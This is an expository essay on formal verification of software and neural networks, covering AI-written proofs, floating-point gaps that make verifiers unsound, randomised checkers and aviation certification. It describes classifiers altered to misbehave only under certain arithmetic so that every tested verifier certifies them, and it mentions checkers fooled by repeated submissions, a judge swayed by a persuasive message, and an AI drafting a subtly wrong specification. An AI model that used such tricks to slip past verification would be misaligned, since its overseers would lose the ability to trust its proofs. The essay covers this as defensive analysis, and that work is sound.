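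OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines, or about 600,000 lines for a program with 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, an XML parsing library. A proof of the fixed program doesn't cover the older version still installed on people's computers.

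These guarantees have other limits:

- They cover the tested entry points, and a library may have other functions that crash.
- They do not require the output to be correct. A program that ignores its input and exits at once would satisfy the same specification.
- They assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux system, with a fixed amount of memory and one thread.
- Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, and link them to a different version of the standard C library.

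Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, takes up the last of these limits. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 used language models and human experts to write a Lean proof about a program for ordinary x86 processors. The proof covers every run from the moment Linux starts the program to its exit, including the start-up code of glibc, the usual C library on Linux. The glibc code is the hard part, because its routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 highly optimised instructions on the processor in question, compared with 14 in the simpler library in Anthropic's project.

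Leip lists what people still have to trust: the checker, the model of the processor and operating system, and the theorem's statement. The first two are the same for every program, so one careful review can serve many proofs. Only the statement needs a new close reading each time. The theorem guarantees that every run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way, but it allows a run to crash during start-up. It also assumes that the program runs on one particular processor and that nothing outside the program interferes with it.

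Google DeepMind applied the same division of labour to the messaging app Signal. In *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in November that the company's AI agents had written over three million lines of Lean to verify Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the verified program is a small one that sets up one-to-one conversations and exchanges messages, not the whole Signal library.

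### What the checker cannot check

As proofs become easier to produce, errors in the specification become the larger danger. A kernel will accept a valid proof that a program meets its specification even if the specification is wrong. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited a benchmark in which AI systems write programs in Lean and prove them correct. The audit found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of the 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted.

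The program described in the theorem may also differ from the program that runs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which Claude translated a software package into Lean and, from a couple of short prompts, produced 16 sets of code changes that fix bugs and timing errors. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but not a way to establish whether the package is correct, because a proof about the translation covers the real code only if the two behave alike. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) uses dedicated translation programs, which adds those programs to the trusted base. Anthropic and Zellic avoid the translation by proving theorems about the machine code itself, but this makes the proofs much longer.

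The software that runs a proved program can also fail. Tests of a verified version of the compression library zlib found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the code that executes compiled Lean programs, according to the researcher's blog kirancodes. The runtime is separate from the kernel, so the proof remained valid, but the proof did not cover the overflow.

These theorems are about software or mathematics, not about the AI system that wrote the proofs. Rocq's acceptance of a proof about libexpat is not evidence that Claude is honest, or that the next program it writes will be safe without its own proof. The method works because a parser has a short specification and a structure that a proof can follow. Claude has neither, and it is far larger than the largest network for which PICID could supply a checked proof, which had 400,000 parameters.

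## What a proof about the model leaves out in deployment

Even if a deterministic verifier has no bugs and an independent program confirms its certificate, the property it proved may not hold for the deployed system. According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a proof about software depends on a property, a model, assumptions, abstractions, and a correspondence between the model and the deployed system. For neural networks this correspondence is weaker than it looks, because verifiers analyze networks over the real numbers, while deployed networks compute with rounded ones. The property can also be much narrower than the safety goal behind it.

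### Rounded sums depend on their order

The double-precision format, which uses 64 bits per number, can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³ but only the even ones just above it. A computer that adds 1 to 2⁵³ therefore rounds the result back to 2⁵³. Evaluated from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives the correct answer, 1. In the 32-bit single-precision format, the same rounding happens at 2²⁴, or about 17 million, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

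Every unit in a network adds up many numbers. A GPU splits this sum among many small processors and combines the partial results. The order of addition can depend on the chip, the software library and the number of inputs processed together, and it can change from one run to the next. In an ordinary network, a different order usually changes only the last few digits of the output.

Rounding errors in the last few digits rarely matter. The example network satisfies y ≤ 2.5 with a margin of 0.5, far more than any rounding error. Even the tight limit y ≤ 2 holds in single precision with the usual rounding to the nearest number. But on a processor set to round upwards, the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2⁻³⁰ gives y ≈ 2.0000002, so the running network violates a requirement that the real-number network provably meets.

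Careful verifiers allow only for their own rounding. They round the lower end of each computed range down and the upper end up, so the range is certain to contain the exact real-number output. Slides from Continental (2026), a car-parts maker that works with the University of Szeged, illustrate why this is not enough with the example of a unit that adds 1, 1 and 2⁵³.

| Order of addition | Result in double precision | Range a verifier computes in that order |
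|---|---|---|
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | Exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |

If a verifier adds the small numbers first, it proves that the output is exactly 2⁵³ + 2. This is correct for real numbers, but a machine that starts with the large number outputs 2⁵³, which is outside the proved range.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, therefore distinguish two standards. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds cover the output of the real-number network, and practically sound if they cover every output that the deployed network can produce. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds and their usual refinements, including zonotopes, DeepPoly and CROWN, are not practically sound in general when the order of the additions is unknown. They suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. Adding the largest numbers first,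 for instance, does not always give the lowest result.

### A test that every verifier failed

To test real tools, the team then made five altered versions of a handwritten-digit classifier that work normally in one numerical environment and misclassify almost everything in another. Two react to the precision of the arithmetic and three to the order of the additions. Their accuracy on test images is 98.11% in normal operation and 0.11% when the hidden behaviour appears. One network scored 0.11% on a GPU that received the images one at a time, and 98.11% on the same GPU with the same software when the images came in groups of ten.

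Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test images. A practically sound verifier should have certified none of them, because each altered network can misclassify nearly every image in at least one environment.

| What the altered network reacts to | Configurations that certified no image |
|---|---|
| Precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy case | 10 of 10 |
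| Order of addition, harder case | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest case | 0 of 10 |

The precision result matters most in practice. Nine of the ten configurations computed in double precision, but Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the main machine-learning libraries typically default to single precision. The hardest case involving the order of computation is less alarming, because that network behaved normally in all eight environments the team tried. They argue that a verifier should catch it anyway, because it is hard to list every order a complex system might use.

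These failures all require someone to tamper with the network before verification. That is a danger for a company that buys networks from a supplier it cannot fully trust. A network that developers trained themselves is very unlikely to contain such a mechanism by accident. Its main numerical risk comes from inputs whose outputs lie very close to the specified limit.

### Counterexamples that fail on another machine

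Such borderline cases turned up in VNN-COMP 2025 without any tampering. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated the specification on the machine where a tool had found them but not on the machine where the organisers checked them. They had not noticed this problem in earlier years. They published two sets of results, one that accepts a counterexample only if it violates the specification on the organisers' machine and one that also accepts near misses of up to 10⁻⁶. For outputs between 8 and 16, that tolerance is about the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers.

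| Tool | Wrong or unsupported answers, no tolerance | With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

α,β-CROWN and nnenum had no errors under either rule. For each of the other tools, the number of correct "holds" verdicts fell by exactly as much as the number of errors rose. The additional errors are therefore all "holds" verdicts that a newly accepted counterexample contradicted.

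The errors in the second column are not necessarily false proofs. If the largest output of a network is 2.4999999 and the limit is 2.5, "holds" is correct, but the tolerant rule scores it as an error. SobolBox and NNV also base some of their verdicts on samples, not proofs. The results for CORA, NeuralSAT and PyRAT are more informative because these tools aim at proof. In total, 32 of their verdicts changed from right to wrong because of a difference of one millionth. An engineer can avoid this ambiguity by verifying a slightly stricter requirement, such as y ≤ 2.499 instead of y ≤ 2.5.

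### Verifying the code that runs

Another response is to verify the program instead of the idealised network. Software verifiers for C programs can follow the processor's rounding rules exactly, and engineers already use them to find bugs in industrial code. Manino and colleagues give an example of what such a tool can catch. The activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows, but in single precision it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.9374999 at x = 15.000003. A proof that a network with SoftSign units is monotone may therefore not apply to its code.

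To test how well this works, Manino and colleagues wrote 912 small verification problems in C, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the correct answers from exhaustive testing or from how they had built the problems. Eight leading software verifiers gave correct verdicts on 11% of the problems on average and incorrect ones on 3%, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Functions such as tanh are also difficult to verify, because C's standard mathematical library leaves their exact rounding to each implementation. Giving the tools explicit code for these functions hardly helped.

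The tools have improved since the team released an earlier version of the problems in 2023, so these figures may soon be out of date. For now, engineers have to choose between verifiers that can handle large networks and verifiers that follow the code.

The files that store networks also don't specify exactly what the networks compute. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) note that ONNX, the standard format, has no formal semantics. Its documentation described convolution, one of the most common operations in image networks, only as an operator that "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". So a verifier and a deployed program can read the same file and compute slightly different functions. A working group has started on a stricter version of the format for safety-related systems.

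### Margins, reproducible inference and fixed-point arithmetic

A verifier can cover every order of addition by adding a margin to its bounds. *TAO* (2025) derives the standard worst-case limit for a sum of n numbers:

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ γ(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = (n − 1)u/(1 − (n − 1)u)

Here u is the largest relative error of a single addition, which is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision and 2⁻⁵³ in double. The right-hand side depends only on how many numbers there are and how large they are, so the error limit is the same for every order of addition. For 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, the error limit is about 4. The exact sum is 1, so the verifier gets a range of roughly −3 to 5, which contains both 0 and 1.

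The margin is usually far too cautious. For a sum of a thousand numbers of size 1 in single precision, it is 0.06, although the real error is nearly always much smaller because many rounding errors cancel. Each layer adds its own margin, which later layers can magnify. According to Continental's slides, the Szeged project has since built a verifier that handles changes in the order of operations, which would make it one of the first designed for practical soundness.

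No such margin is necessary if the order of addition is known. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds contain the deployed output if the network always adds in one fixed order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. This is a good argument for reproducible inference, in which the same input always gives exactly the same output. Developers can achieve this by fixing the hardware and software versions and using routines that add in the same order however many inputs are processed together, though this may make the network slower. Reproducible inference would probably also have prevented BEAVER's verdicts from changing between runs.

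However, repeatability alone does not make a proof sound. If the verifier assumes a different order of addition from the one the network uses, the network produces the same unexpected output every time. The proof also needs rechecking whenever a new library version changes that order.

Fixed-point arithmetic removes the dependence on the order of addition. It stores each number as a whole number of equal steps, such as 1/256. Whole numbers have the same sum in any order, as long as no total grows too large for its storage. Products still need rounding, because the product of two multiples of 1/256 is a multiple of 1/65,536. But if the program adds up all of a unit's products before it rounds, the rounding error is at most 1/512 per unit, however many products there are. A verifier can add that error to its bounds at each unit.

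Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a promising route to verification that is sound in practice. Its evenly spaced values make it less accurate for very small and very large numbers. Verifying the exact bits of a quantised network is also PSPACE-hard, but a verifier that uses the error limit doesn't need to track individual bits.

Large language models raise the same problem on a much bigger scale. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project to build software that serves language models to many users at once, with machine-checked proofs that the fully optimised version implements the intended function. One optimisation, continuous batching, groups requests from different users as they arrive. Grouping can change the order of additions, which can slightly change the output, so the theorem will have to define which differences are acceptable.

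### A robustness ball is not road safety

Even a proof that covers every rounding error is only as useful as its specification. A robustness proof for a pedestrian detector covers only a small ball of images around one photograph. If each pixel may change by up to 8/255, the ball contains copies of the photograph with faint noise, but not a picture of the same person one step to the left, at dusk or through a wet windscreen. Those changes alter many pixels by much more than 8/255. Cars encounter them all the time, but rarely encounter the faint noise unless someone is attacking the system.

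A model can also easily be robust but useless. A car would never move if it relied on a detector that answered "pedestrian" for every image, yet that detector is perfectly robust around every photograph of a pedestrian.

Ideally, the specification would cover every image the car's camera could record in operation. Cordeiro and colleagues call this set the data manifold and explain that it usually has no precise mathematical definition. Engineers approximate it by the union of small regions around the training images. The proofs then cover only situations close to those in the training data, but many accidents happen in situations the developers had not collected.

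A full specification would also need a formula for which grids of pixels show a pedestrian. People can't agree on the edge cases even in words. Someone pushing a bicycle probably counts, but a child on a scooter may not, and a life-size photograph on a bus shelter certainly should not. Even if the engineers settled these questions, they would still have to translate the answers into conditions on millions of brightness values, and a formula that did this would largely remove the need for the network.

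Specifications are easier to write when the inputs are physical measurements. The ACAS Xu networks for aircraft receive distances, angles and speeds, and the system's designers wrote down properties the networks should have. One is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. A verifier can check this exactly, but a network that always advised a strong left turn would also pass, so the property is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

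Errors can also arise when engineers translate a requirement into a verifier's query. Engineers think in metres or sentences, but the query is about the numbers that enter the network. Cordeiro and colleagues call this difference the embedding gap. If a network expects distances rescaled to between −0.5 and 0.5, and an engineer rescales a limit wrongly, the verifier will prove a statement about the wrong aircraft positions. Specification languages such as Vehicle and CAISAR reduce this risk by letting engineers state properties at a higher level and translating them automatically. Vehicle can also connect the result to a proof about the larger system.

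For these reasons, a proof is only one piece of evidence in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) asks assessors to check whether the proofs are sound, whether they cover the critical properties, and whether the verified model matches the implemented system.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

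Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) to specify safety through a system's effects on the world instead of its outputs. Their framework has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and which allows for uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
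- a verifier, which produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model

The car-following proof by Prebet and colleagues is a small example of this structure. The world model is a set of equations of motion with limits on braking, the specification is that the cars never collide, and KeYmaera X checks the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend the idea to far more capable systems.

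The proposal has three advantages. A specification about effects can forbid a collision directly, without listing the right output for every input. People could use plans from an AI system they do not trust, as long as each plan came with a valid proof. Because the world model is written down, critics can examine its assumptions, which is impossible when the only evidence is a record of good behaviour.

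The main objection concerns the world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that the proposal aims far beyond the models that structural engineers use to estimate forces and tolerances in bridges and buildings. A bridge model covers a few materials and loads, and engineers add generous safety factors because they know it is incomplete. A world model for a general-purpose AI system would also have to describe how people react to what the system writes. Much simpler models have already turned out to be incomplete. For example, the g-force on an F-16 slightly exceeded a limit that had been proved using a model of the aircraft.

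Capable systems make this problem worse. A planner that searches for the best action according to a model tends to find actions that look good only because the model is wrong. Errors that would hardly matter for a randomly chosen action can then determine the outcome.

Supporters can reply that a world model does not have to be exact, as long as it allows for everything that may happen. The hot-water tank's shield did this by allowing for any outflow between 0 and 1 litre per second. This is a good answer for a tank, but a model of a city or an economy that allows for everything plausible may be so permissive that no useful action can be proved safe.

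In the LessWrong discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a supporter argues instead that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be formally verified. The supporter expects both stronger adversaries and much better mathematical tools within a decade, and accepts that the transition may be very hard. Designing for verification is a convincing approach for software and hardware, which engineers can rebuild, but it helps much less with human behaviour or the weather, which no one designs. The disagreement depends largely on how much of the danger from AI comes through systems that people can describe exactly.

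### ARIA's turn towards software

The UK research agency ARIA has committed £59 million to the idea through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the agency would stop funding specialised AI systems to use its verification tools, because ordinary frontier models were improving faster than expected, and would invest in the tools instead.

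Dalrymple directed the programme at that time. His successor, Ammann, published a new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The plan moves £18 million from training AI models to the toolkit, which should let large numbers of AI agents write formal models and proofs. Ammann also judges that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. Its first application is cybersecurity, and ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists an open funding track for this work. Keystone is one of the projects, and according to the call that funded it, "speed from AI does not require trust in AI".

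This choice addresses the objections well, because a program and the processor it runs on have exact descriptions, which makes the world model much less of a guess. As evidence that the method works in practice, Ammann cites an earlier US military research programme in which formally verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems such as a helicopter. The plan still includes more ambitious goals, such as power grids, medical devices and scientific models, but they depend on progress that the current programme has yet to make.

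Ammann acknowledges two weak points. First, as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to understand and audit. These also contain choices about acceptable risk that cannot be settled mathematically. Second, although a proof checker removes the need to trust AI blindly, how much AI can help still depends on how reliable and well aligned it is. For example, an AI system might draft a subtly wrong specification that a tired reviewer approves.

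*AI Security Priorities* (2026) draws a similar boundary for the computers that run AI systems. It recommends proofs that an agent can operate only within approved systems and that limits on copying data out are reliably enforced. It accepts that such proofs cannot remove all risks, but argues that securing the parts that can be defined formally still leaves an agent far fewer ways to exploit the system. For example, a proof that no program can escape from a particular sandbox covers any model run in it, however large, but not what the model might persuade a person outside the sandbox to do.

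## Why the part that carries the guarantee is usually deterministic

Many of the methods described so far use randomness. Verifiers attack a network from random starting points, some tools sample inputs to decide where to split the input space, and language models sample candidate proofs. But the program that gives the final verdict of "holds" is nearly always deterministic, whether it is a bound-propagation tool, a shield or a proof kernel. People give several reasons for this, and most of them are good reasons to want a very low chance of error, which is a different property from determinism.

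### Claims about every input

Safety requirements often contain the words "always" or "never". Brown, Delseny and colleagues point out in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* that a finite set of tests cannot in general verify such a requirement. An attacker can also keep submitting a failing input that random testing would almost never produce.

This rules out samples as evidence for a claim about every input, but not a verifier that uses random numbers in some other way. One example of an "always" claim is that a table of 16 million numbers is the product of two given matrices, because every entry has to be right. A randomised check described below can confirm this with a negligible chance of error.

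Some claims are themselves about probabilities. *Science of Safe AI* calls probabilistic and statistical verification "more natural" for AI systems because of the uncertainty in the models.

### Errors that add up

If a company certifies 10,000 images and each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, it should expect about ten wrong certificates. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 10,000 are right is about 1 in 22,000.

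A wrong verdict is more serious when one conclusion depends on every verdict. Branch and bound may split an input set into 10,000 regions, and a single wrong "holds" can hide a violation. Exact proofs don't have this problem. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, proves that if every region in a partition has a valid certificate, the whole set is safe. The certificates combine into one proof, and adding regions doesn't make it less certain.

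However, a tester can keep the total chance of any error over 10,000 verdicts to at most 0.1% by lowering α to one in ten million for each verdict, even if the errors are not independent. Because the number of failure-free samples needed grows only with ln(1/α), each verdict takes about 2.3 times as many samples as it would at α = 0.1%. Accumulation is therefore a good argument against a 0.1% error chance per verdict, but only a weak argument against randomness in general. If each verdict had an error chance of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the chance of any error in a million verdicts would be below 10⁻²⁴.

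### Retrying until the checker accepts

Suppose a checker uses fresh random draws on each run and wrongly accepts a bad candidate with probability 1%. Someone who submits the same bad candidate up to 100 times gets it accepted with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

A checker that sometimes accepts invalid proofs is a bigger problem now that AI systems can produce candidate proofs in bulk. If 1% of a language model's proofs are valid, and the checker accepts every valid proof and 1% of the invalid ones, then almost half of the proofs it accepts are invalid.

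Resubmitting the same candidate to a deterministic checker is pointless, but the generator can submit a different one. For example, a trained classifier with fixed weights is deterministic, but if it wrongly accepts 1% of bad candidates, it has a 63% chance of accepting at least one of 100 unrelated bad candidates.

Repeating a check with fresh randomness can make errors much rarer. If the checker accepts each bad candidate at most 1% of the time, and its errors are independent between runs, then a bad candidate has at most a 10⁻²⁰ chance of being accepted ten times in a row. With 100 attempts, the chance that any bad candidate passes is still at most 10⁻¹⁸. Running a language-model judge ten times does not give this guarantee, because a persuasive message may fool the judge on nearly every run.

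### Repeating and auditing a verdict

Reviews, analyses and tests are the three ways to meet the verification objectives for airborne software. Brown and colleagues describe reviews as qualitative and analyses as repeatable. Because an analysis is repeatable, investigators can rerun it after an accident and should get the original verdict. Engineers can also rule out chance as the cause when a verdict changes between two versions of a network.

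A randomised tool can offer nearly the same thing by recording its random draws, but an auditor then has to ask whether the operator tried many seeds and kept one that gave a favourable verdict. The operator can address this concern by committing to the seed in advance or taking it from a public source. A deterministic tool has the modest advantage of not needing this precaution.

In practice, deterministic verifiers are also not fully repeatable. Those that run on GPUs may compute slightly different sums on different runs, and a verifier that returns "holds" on one machine can run out of time on a slower one and return "unknown". More importantly, rerunning a faulty tool can produce the same wrong answer. A certificate is much better for an audit than a repeatable run, because the auditor can check it with a program that somebody else wrote.

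### Proving the checker correct

A small checker can itself be proved sound. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) gives the example of HOL Light, a proof assistant whose kernel has about 400 lines. A stronger version of HOL Light proved this kernel sound. The stronger version was needed because, by a theorem of Kurt Gödel, a sound prover of this kind cannot prove its own soundness.

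Whole verifiers are usually too complex for such a proof, so some produce certificates for a small checker to verify instead. Komendantskaya (2025) warns in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* that even complete verifiers have bugs and numerical errors that an attacker can exploit.

A learned judge is harder still to verify, partly because of its size and partly because nobody has defined "dishonest" precisely enough to prove that a judge never accepts a dishonest message. Developers can therefore only estimate the judge's error rate from examples. A proof can still include a learned component when the conditions it must meet are exact, as with neural barrier functions.

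This argument favours small programs with exact specifications, and a randomised checker can be as small as a deterministic one. However, proving a randomised checker correct takes more mathematics. Komendantskaya notes that verifiers with probabilistic guarantees still lack proof certificates, and that checking such certificates will require libraries of formalised probability theory. For now, that is a practical reason to prefer deterministic checkers.

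### A deterministic tool can be wrong every time

Determinism gives no protection against a false "holds". A program that answers "holds" to every query is perfectly deterministic.

A more realistic tool might have a bug that makes it accept one unsafe network in 10,000. Developers who keep retraining until the verifier accepts could trigger this bug by accident. Over 10,000 unsafe networks, there is a 63% chance that the verifier wrongly accepts one. It will then accept that network on every later run, whereas a randomised checker that wrongly accepted a network would probably reject it on a second run. The altered digit classifiers of Szász and colleagues show that someone can also exploit a verifier's weakness on purpose.

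Rushby is less concerned that a good deterministic tool will prove something false than that the formalisation is wrong or the analysis has gaps. All the major verification systems had contained flaws by 2009, but he knew of no false result that had reached wider use. He suggests that an assessor could put the probability of a wrongly verified theorem at 10⁻⁵ or lower for a tool with a small trusted kernel or several independent checkers.

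That number is a degree of belief, not a measured frequency, and it draws on experience with people using provers in good faith. A generator that submits millions of candidates would test a prover much more harshly. The estimate is still useful for comparison. If the tool itself may be wrong with probability 10⁻⁵, an additional error chance of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ from random draws makes no practical difference.

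### Freivalds' randomised check

Suppose a fast but untrusted chip multiplies two n × n matrices, A and B, and returns a result C. Recomputing the product in the usual way takes about n³ multiplications. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper check:

1. Draw a vector r whose entries are 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2.
2. Compute Br, then A(Br), and separately Cr.
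3. Reject C if A(Br) and Cr differ.

A correct C always passes if the arithmetic is exact, while a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/2. To prove the bound, let D = AB − C, and suppose D has a nonzero entry in row i and column j. C can pass only if row i of D times r is zero. With every other entry of r fixed, changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes this product by that nonzero entry, so at most one of the two values can give zero.

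For example, if the correct product has rows (3, 2) and (7, 4) and the chip returns (3, 2) and (7, 5), the check catches the error whenever the second entry of r is 1, which happens in half of all draws. After 100 independent rounds, the probability of accepting a wrong product is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. For n = 4,096, the 100 rounds take about a fourteenth as much computation as recomputing the product.

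The draws have to be unpredictable. If the chip's designer knows r will be (1, 1), the chip can return the rows (3, 2) and (6, 5). Both entries in the second row are wrong, but 6 + 5 equals 7 + 4, so the errors cancel and the check passes every time. Fixing the seed in advance would make this checker repeatable, but its guarantee would no longer hold.

This example may seem to contradict the conclusion in the section on statistical bounds that testing for very rare failures is impractical. The table compares the two kinds of check.

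| Chance of missing the fault | Rounds of Freivalds' check | Random tests, if one input in a billion fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 4.6 billion |
| 0.0001% | 20 | 13.8 billion |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 100 | 69 billion |

Both numbers grow by about the same factor from one row to the next, so extra confidence takes about the same relative increase in draws in both cases. The cases differ in how likely a single draw is to expose an error. Multiplying by a random vector spreads any error, however small, so that at least half of all possible vectors expose it. Nothing spreads a neural network's errors in this way. A network can violate its specification in one tiny region of the input space and satisfy it everywhere else, and a random test is then very unlikely to find the violation.

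The two checks also use randomness from different sources. Freivalds' checker draws r itself, so its error bound holds for every wrong matrix, including one designed by an adversary. A tester who estimates a failure rate doesn't control which inputs the system receives in operation.

Software that generates encryption keys commonly uses a randomised check of this kind, the Miller–Rabin test, to decide whether a large number is prime. A composite number passes each round with probability at most 1/4. A deterministic test with a proven polynomial running time has existed since 2002, but it is much slower in practice.

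### Proofs that a network ran correctly

Running a neural network consists largely of matrix multiplication, so similar ideas can check a network's computation. One is the interactive proof, in which a powerful but untrusted prover convinces a weaker verifier by answering its random questions. For instance, a cloud provider could prove that it ran the network a customer paid for, instead of a cheaper one.

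The usual method turns the computation into statements about polynomials over a finite set of numbers. If the prover cheats, two polynomials that should be identical will differ. Two different polynomials of degree at most d can agree at no more than d points, so the verifier compares them at one random point. With d = 1,000 and 2¹²⁸ possible points, a false claim passes with probability below 10⁻³⁵. As with Freivalds' products, any difference shows up at nearly every point. ReLUs are not polynomials, so the prover has to supply extra information about them. The network also has to use whole numbers instead of floating-point ones.

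A zero-knowledge proof also hides the prover's secrets. A company could prove that a particular audited network produced an answer without revealing the network's weights. Such a proof usually covers one run on one input, so it doesn't establish robustness. But the company could also prove in zero knowledge that a secret network has a valid verification certificate. That conclusion would cover every input in the specification, with a negligible chance of error from the check.

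Many practical systems replace the verifier's random questions with the output of a hash function, a fixed scrambling procedure applied to the proof so far. This makes the checker deterministic, but the prover can retry in private until a false proof passes. With an error chance of 1%, that would take about 100 attempts. The only protection against retrying is a low error chance, so designers aim for about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which gives even 2⁶⁰ attempts at most about a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of success. The guarantee also assumes that nobody can break the hash function.

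### What aviation standards require

Civil aviation has some of the most detailed rules on what counts as evidence. A catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the life of an aircraft type. Rushby reconstructs the usual limit from a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in total. If there are 100 potentially catastrophic failures, each can have a probability of only about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

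Nobody can measure such a rate for flight software by testing, so the standards require evidence of correctness instead. They sort software into levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The levels correspond only loosely to the required probabilities. DO-178B, the standard in force when Rushby was writing, had 57 objectives for level C and 65 for level B. Rushby asks how eight more objectives could reduce a failure probability from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷.

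The current standard, DO-178C, has a supplement on formal methods called DO-333. Brown and colleagues described the conditions proposed during its drafting. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, and engineers must justify the method's soundness and every assumption it relies on. A sound method can never report a false property as true. The published supplement still requires evidence of soundness, according to MathWorks' *Qualified Model Verification* (2017).

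None of these conditions requires determinism. A solver that picks its next case at random can meet them, because it still returns "holds" only when it has proved the property. On a strict reading, Freivalds' randomized check of matrix products does not meet them, because it can accept a wrong product, even if the chance of that is only 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

A sound analysis can replace some tests. In 2002, according to Military Embedded Systems, Airbus proved that A380 software met its low-level requirements instead of running unit tests. But Brown and colleagues insist that testing the executable program will always be mandatory. Engineers derive those tests from the requirements instead of drawing them at random, so passing them does not support any particular failure rate.

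Engineers also need evidence that they can depend on a tool's output. A companion standard, DO-330, explains how to provide it through a process called qualification. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes a study from 2014 to 2016 in which Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa simulated the qualification of a model checker called Kind 2. They also investigated whether they could feasibly qualify a separate certificate checker instead of the model checker, which would bring the benefit of small trusted checkers into certification. A second NASA-commissioned study, *Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Strategy Final Report* by Bush, Oglesby and colleagues, looked at ways to reduce the risk of using several formal tools in a chain.

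### Statistical evidence in the new AI rules

Existing standards work badly for neural networks. For example, testers of ordinary software measure coverage, the share of code their tests exercise. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) notes that a single test can achieve 100% coverage of a network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree.

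The new rules therefore give statistics a much larger role. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks developers for quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a network may perform on new data. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers typically support these bounds with extensive testing and theoretical analysis. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects requirements for a network's expected error and for the statistical confidence in its output, neither of which is a claim about every input.

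Formal methods are still useful. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises a report that the agency and Collins Aerospace published in April 2023 on a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings, for use in maintenance on the ground. The project used formal methods and supporting statistical techniques to assess data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour. It concluded that formal tools must scale better to handle larger networks. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2023) precisely defines stability and monotonicity for such a network.

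The rules themselves are unfinished:

- **EASA's regulations.** The agency opened a consultation on its first proposed AI specifications in November 2025. EASA wrote them in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.
- **EASA's technical guidance.** EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August on a third issue, which adds reinforcement learning and operations where no human may be present.
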